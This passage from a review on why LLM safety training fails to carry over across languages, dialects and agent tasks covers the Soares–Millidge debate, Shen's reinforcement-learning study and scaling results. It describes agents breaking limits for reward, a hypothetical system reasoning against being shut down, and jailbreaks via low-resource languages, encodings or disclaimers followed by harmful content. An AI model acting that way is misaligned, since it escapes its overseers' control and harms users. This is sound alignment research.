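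Training results do not settle whether the surface account is correct. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. This fits the surface account, because related languages share many words. But a model may also represent their meanings in similar ways, so a shared concept of harm could produce the same result.

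The threshold account explains why pushing a model along its harmfulness direction restored refusals in low-resource languages. It works less well for Swahili and Amharic, where a probe was poor at distinguishing harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues question whether models have one concept of harm that all languages share.

Mismatched generalization is the best explanation for failures on text that a model understands well, such as Claude Sonnet 4's harmful replies in Chinese. But it is hard to refute, because any unsafe answer to a well-understood request can be attributed to a gap in safety training. To make the explanation testable, researchers would have to specify beforehand which kinds of text the training covers.

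Poor comprehension works best as an explanation for small models. Aya 101, a multilingual model, gave harmful answers at a rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Anyanwu and colleagues attribute this to poor comprehension, since the model understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) tries to keep language failures out of its safety results by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers instead of judging free-form replies.

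None of the four accounts explains both Claude's failures in Chinese and GPT-3.5's deflections in African languages. Each may be right for different models, or for the same model given different kinds of text.

### The dispute between Soares and Millidge

The idea that abilities generalize further than safety training is a narrow version of a broader, disputed claim about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares expected a "sharp left turn", in which some future system would become good enough at reasoning to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and its good behaviour would break down at the same time.

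The argument is that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about accurate thinking, so a system can learn to reason well from almost any of them. Nothing similar draws its goals towards the ones its developers want, because accurate reasoning is useful for any goal. Greater ability can also undermine earlier training. A system that has learned to let people shut it down may later work out that it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it led to offspring, but people who understand this still use contraception.

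Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argued the opposite: judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. Millidge gives five reasons:

- The reward model that scores replies during training is often a small addition to a much larger model.
- A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad, whereas acting well under uncertainty is much harder.
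- Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and the same seems to hold for judging and achieving outcomes.
- People seldom go wrong by mistaking bad situations for good ones. More often they don't know what they want or can't get it.
- Children know what they want long before they can bring it about.

Millidge adds that a reward model may still have flaws that a more powerful system could exploit, and admits not fully understanding how training instils values.

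The two arguments partly address different questions. Most of Millidge's reasons concern whether a system can tell good outcomes from bad ones, while Soares asks whether it will pursue the good ones. For example, people may understand evolution perfectly well and still use contraception.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the AI company Goodfire, defends Soares's side with an argument about how models discover their mistakes. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. When it uses such an answer to design a bridge, the simulation fails and the model can trace the error. But if the model has learned to value making people dependent on it, along with being kind, no failed simulation will reveal that as a mistake, because the model can judge its values only by the values it already has.

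*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, relates the disagreement to how closely people supervise AI systems. Someone who has no idea how to make a plague can still object to making one, so people who follow each step can judge options that are new to them. But if systems keep developing new ideas and options without supervision, they will end up in situations where nobody has tested their motives. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

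Studies of refusal across languages partly support both sides. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B labelled harmful prompts well, which fits Millidge's view that judging is the easier task, but those judgements did not determine how it replied. Assuming the worst when unsure also disadvantages people who write in unfamiliar ways, as the refusals of harmless Arabizi prompts showed.

The result closest to Soares's claim is that Llama 3 8B's abilities carried over to an artificial code further than its refusals did. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the model acquired a new goal.

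### Refusals and goals

Whether a chatbot refuses a request is weak evidence about its goals. A model that misses "wi'oot her kennin" (Scots for "without her knowing") has made a reading error, which is not a good reason to think it has different goals in Scots. And a model that refuses harmful requests in every language might still behave badly while working alone on a long task, even if nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

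*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes behaving well in situations that people can check from behaving well for the right reasons, which would justify confidence in other situations. Refusal tests cover only situations that people can check. For the same reason, Soares predicted that better scores on alignment tests would create "a false sense of security", and wrote that a model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way. If so, bad scores in Yoruba are not much evidence for the sharp left turn theory either. Soares concedes that, inconveniently, sceptics of the theory are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late.

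Good behaviour on one kind of test can also fail to extend to another. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on either aligned or misaligned documents between pretraining and final training. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour on tests that resembled them, but the effect faded on less similar tests. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the two versions had similar alignment scores. These are early negative results, and other versions of the method may work better.

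### Why safety may be harder to transfer across tasks

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as updating a customer's record through a web browser. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) propose that safe behaviour depends on the details of a task in a more complicated way than ordinary behaviour does. For example, if a drone's destination moves slightly, the drone can usually fly almost the same route. But if that route would now cross a building, the safe route may be very different.

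They proved a version of this for a simple system whose state x changes at each step according to

x_next = A x + B u + D w

Here u is the agent's action and w is an outside disturbance. The matrix A sets how much of the current state persists, while B and D set the effects of the action and the disturbance. The task is a matrix Q, which sets the penalty for each kind of deviation. Another matrix, R, sets the penalty for acting. Each task has a best rule K(Q) for choosing actions. K_unsafe is the best rule when the disturbances are random with an average of zero, and K_safe is the best rule against the worst disturbances within a fixed limit.

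The Lipschitz constant, Lip(K), is the largest change in the rule for a given change in the task. A high value generally makes the rule harder to learn from examples, because similar tasks can need very different actions. Under the theorem's assumptions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extreme values of A, B and R line up. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number and B and R both equal 1, α is 1 and the multiplier is 1/(6A). When A is 0.05, the safe rule is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. When A is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe rule is more sensitive.

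The assumptions are restrictive. Disturbances must die away quickly without any action (A must be below about 0.26 in the simplest case), and the matrices must be symmetric and commute (multiplying them in either order gives the same result). The guarantee is strongest when A is small, but part of the contrast then arises because the unsafe rule barely changes between tasks. In simulations that dropped the assumptions, the safe rule was still consistently more sensitive.

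The researchers also trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers, then tested the agents on new tasks. The language-model agent's error is measured as the percentage of wrong actions, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simple system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
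| Simulated drone | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Simulated drone | Safe, avoids obstacles | 0.6 | 145 |
| Simulated drone | Safe, handles disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Language-model agent | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The language-model agent was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. It learned 24 customer-record tasks from GPT-5.2 and then tried six new ones. The safe teacher followed rules such as warning the user before saving personal information or entering a phone number with too many or too few digits.

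That result is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because an action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly. A proper warning in different words would count as an error. The safe teacher's demonstrations contained 2,673 steps and the unsafe teacher's 2,349, so extra steps such as warnings made up about 12% of the safe teacher's steps. The agent's failure to match those steps could account for the whole nine-point gap on new tasks, whether it gave no warning or phrased one differently. The agent also never saw the safety rules and had to infer them from the demonstrations.

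### Safety that carried over to new wording

Learned safety transferred better in a study where the agent could read the rules. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on tasks where breaking a rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service, and it could finish more work by exceeding the limit. One version of the model learned from the reward alone, while another also lost a fixed amount of reward whenever it broke a rule.

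Shen then gave both versions new tasks that changed the size of the allowance, reworded the permission without changing its meaning, or replaced the overall allowance with a separate limit for each account. Other tests required the agent to renew evidence or approvals when the rules changed partway through. The table shows the share of attempts with each kind of failure. A violation is profitable if it earned more than the best permitted strategy could.

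| Test and failure | Before training | Reward only | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New allowances and wordings, profitable violations | 3% | 47% | under 1% |
| Separate limits for each account, profitable violations | 16% | 78% | 3% |
| Separate limits for each account, any violation | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Changing evidence rules, not completed safely | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Changing evidence rules and permissions, not completed safely | 58% | 55% | 44% |

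The penalty did not work by making the agent overly cautious. When the account limits were raised, the agent completed 99% of the possible work, as much as the version trained on reward alone and more than the original model's 81%.

The new wording had a larger effect on the version without the penalty. With no allowance, its profitable violations rose from 2 to 10 out of 48, but with a small allowance they fell from 38 to 30. The version with the penalty had at most one profitable violation in any of these conditions. Safety training can therefore carry over to a paraphrase, at least when the model understands both wordings.

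Transfer to a different kind of task was weaker. Shen trained another pair of models only on repairing and certifying software, then tested them on allocating a budget. The model trained with the penalty broke a rule in 39 of 62 attempts, and the one trained without it broke a rule in 46. The original model also broke a rule in 39 attempts, so the penalty prevented some of the harm of learning from reward alone but did not make the model safer than it was before training.

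The studies by Slutzky and Shen differ in too many ways to show why one found better transfer. Shen's agent was larger, learned from its own attempts instead of imitating a teacher, and had the rules in front of it during every test. Of these differences, having the rules may matter most for unfamiliar writing. An agent must understand a stated rule to apply it to a new task, so it could lose that advantage if its instructions were in a dialect it read poorly. Neither study tested dialects, mixed languages or harmful requests to a chatbot.

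### What happens as models grow

Larger models usually understand unfamiliar text better, which could make them more or less safe, as the two-threshold model from earlier shows. Suppose a small model's comprehension level is 0.55 for a dialect and 0.1 for a language it barely knows, and a larger model's levels are 1 and 0.55. The table uses the same invented curves to give the chance of a usable harmful answer for three possible refusal thresholds in the larger model.

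| Text | Small model, threshold 0.7 | Larger model, threshold 0.4 | Larger model, threshold 0.7 | Larger model, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 74% | under 1% | 3% | 50% |
| Barely known language | 3% | 12% | 74% | 85% |

If the threshold stays at 0.7, the larger model passes through the risky range for the dialect but enters it for the other language. If refusal improves as quickly as comprehension and the threshold drops to 0.4, the new risk is much smaller. But if the larger model reads both kinds of text better but its safety training covers them less well, the dialect remains dangerous even when the model fully understands it.

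These are inferences from the model. Several studies have tracked safety across model sizes or generations, but they test only parts of the prediction because they did not measure comprehension and usable harm together for each kind of text.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) compared three generations of Qwen models that take both images and text. Attacks succeeded less often against newer and larger models. For example, the success rate fell from 55% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 38% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Safety improved in every language tested, but under some conditions it improved faster in languages with plenty of training text, which widened the gap between those languages and the rest. We would expect this pattern if larger models got better at refusing in every language, but less so in languages with little safety training.

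Size can also make models less safe. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) found that larger Llama 3.1 models handled encoded requests better than smaller ones but were less safe on them. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the rate of unsafe replies from Gemma 3 was 6.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 15.6% for the 12-billion one and 14.5% for the 27-billion one. The larger models sometimes gave an ethical disclaimer and then the harmful content in full. The disclaimer shows that the model detected the harm, so better comprehension would not fix this problem.

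The evidence on filters is mixed too. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) concludes that larger models judge safety better in African languages, though unevenly, with error rates of 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja. But in its tests adapted to local languages and settings, OpenAI's gpt-oss model with 20 billion parameters had an F1 score of 75, while the one with 120 billion had 65. Extra safety training raised the smaller model's score to 78 and lowered the larger one's to 52. The paper suggests that this training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns, but that can't explain why the larger model scored lower before the training.

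Some models seem to understand requests well and still answer safely. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood most of the Yoruba requests that Anyanwu and colleagues tested, and its rate of harmful answers was 7 points lower than in English. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models but gave little benefit to 70-billion-parameter Llama models. This suggests that poor comprehension caused few of the larger models' remaining failures.

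A direct test would score comprehension and usable harm on the same requests in several sizes of one model family. If the two-threshold model is right and refusal does not keep pace with comprehension, then as size increases over the same range, responses should become safer in a dialect and more dangerous in a language the models barely know.
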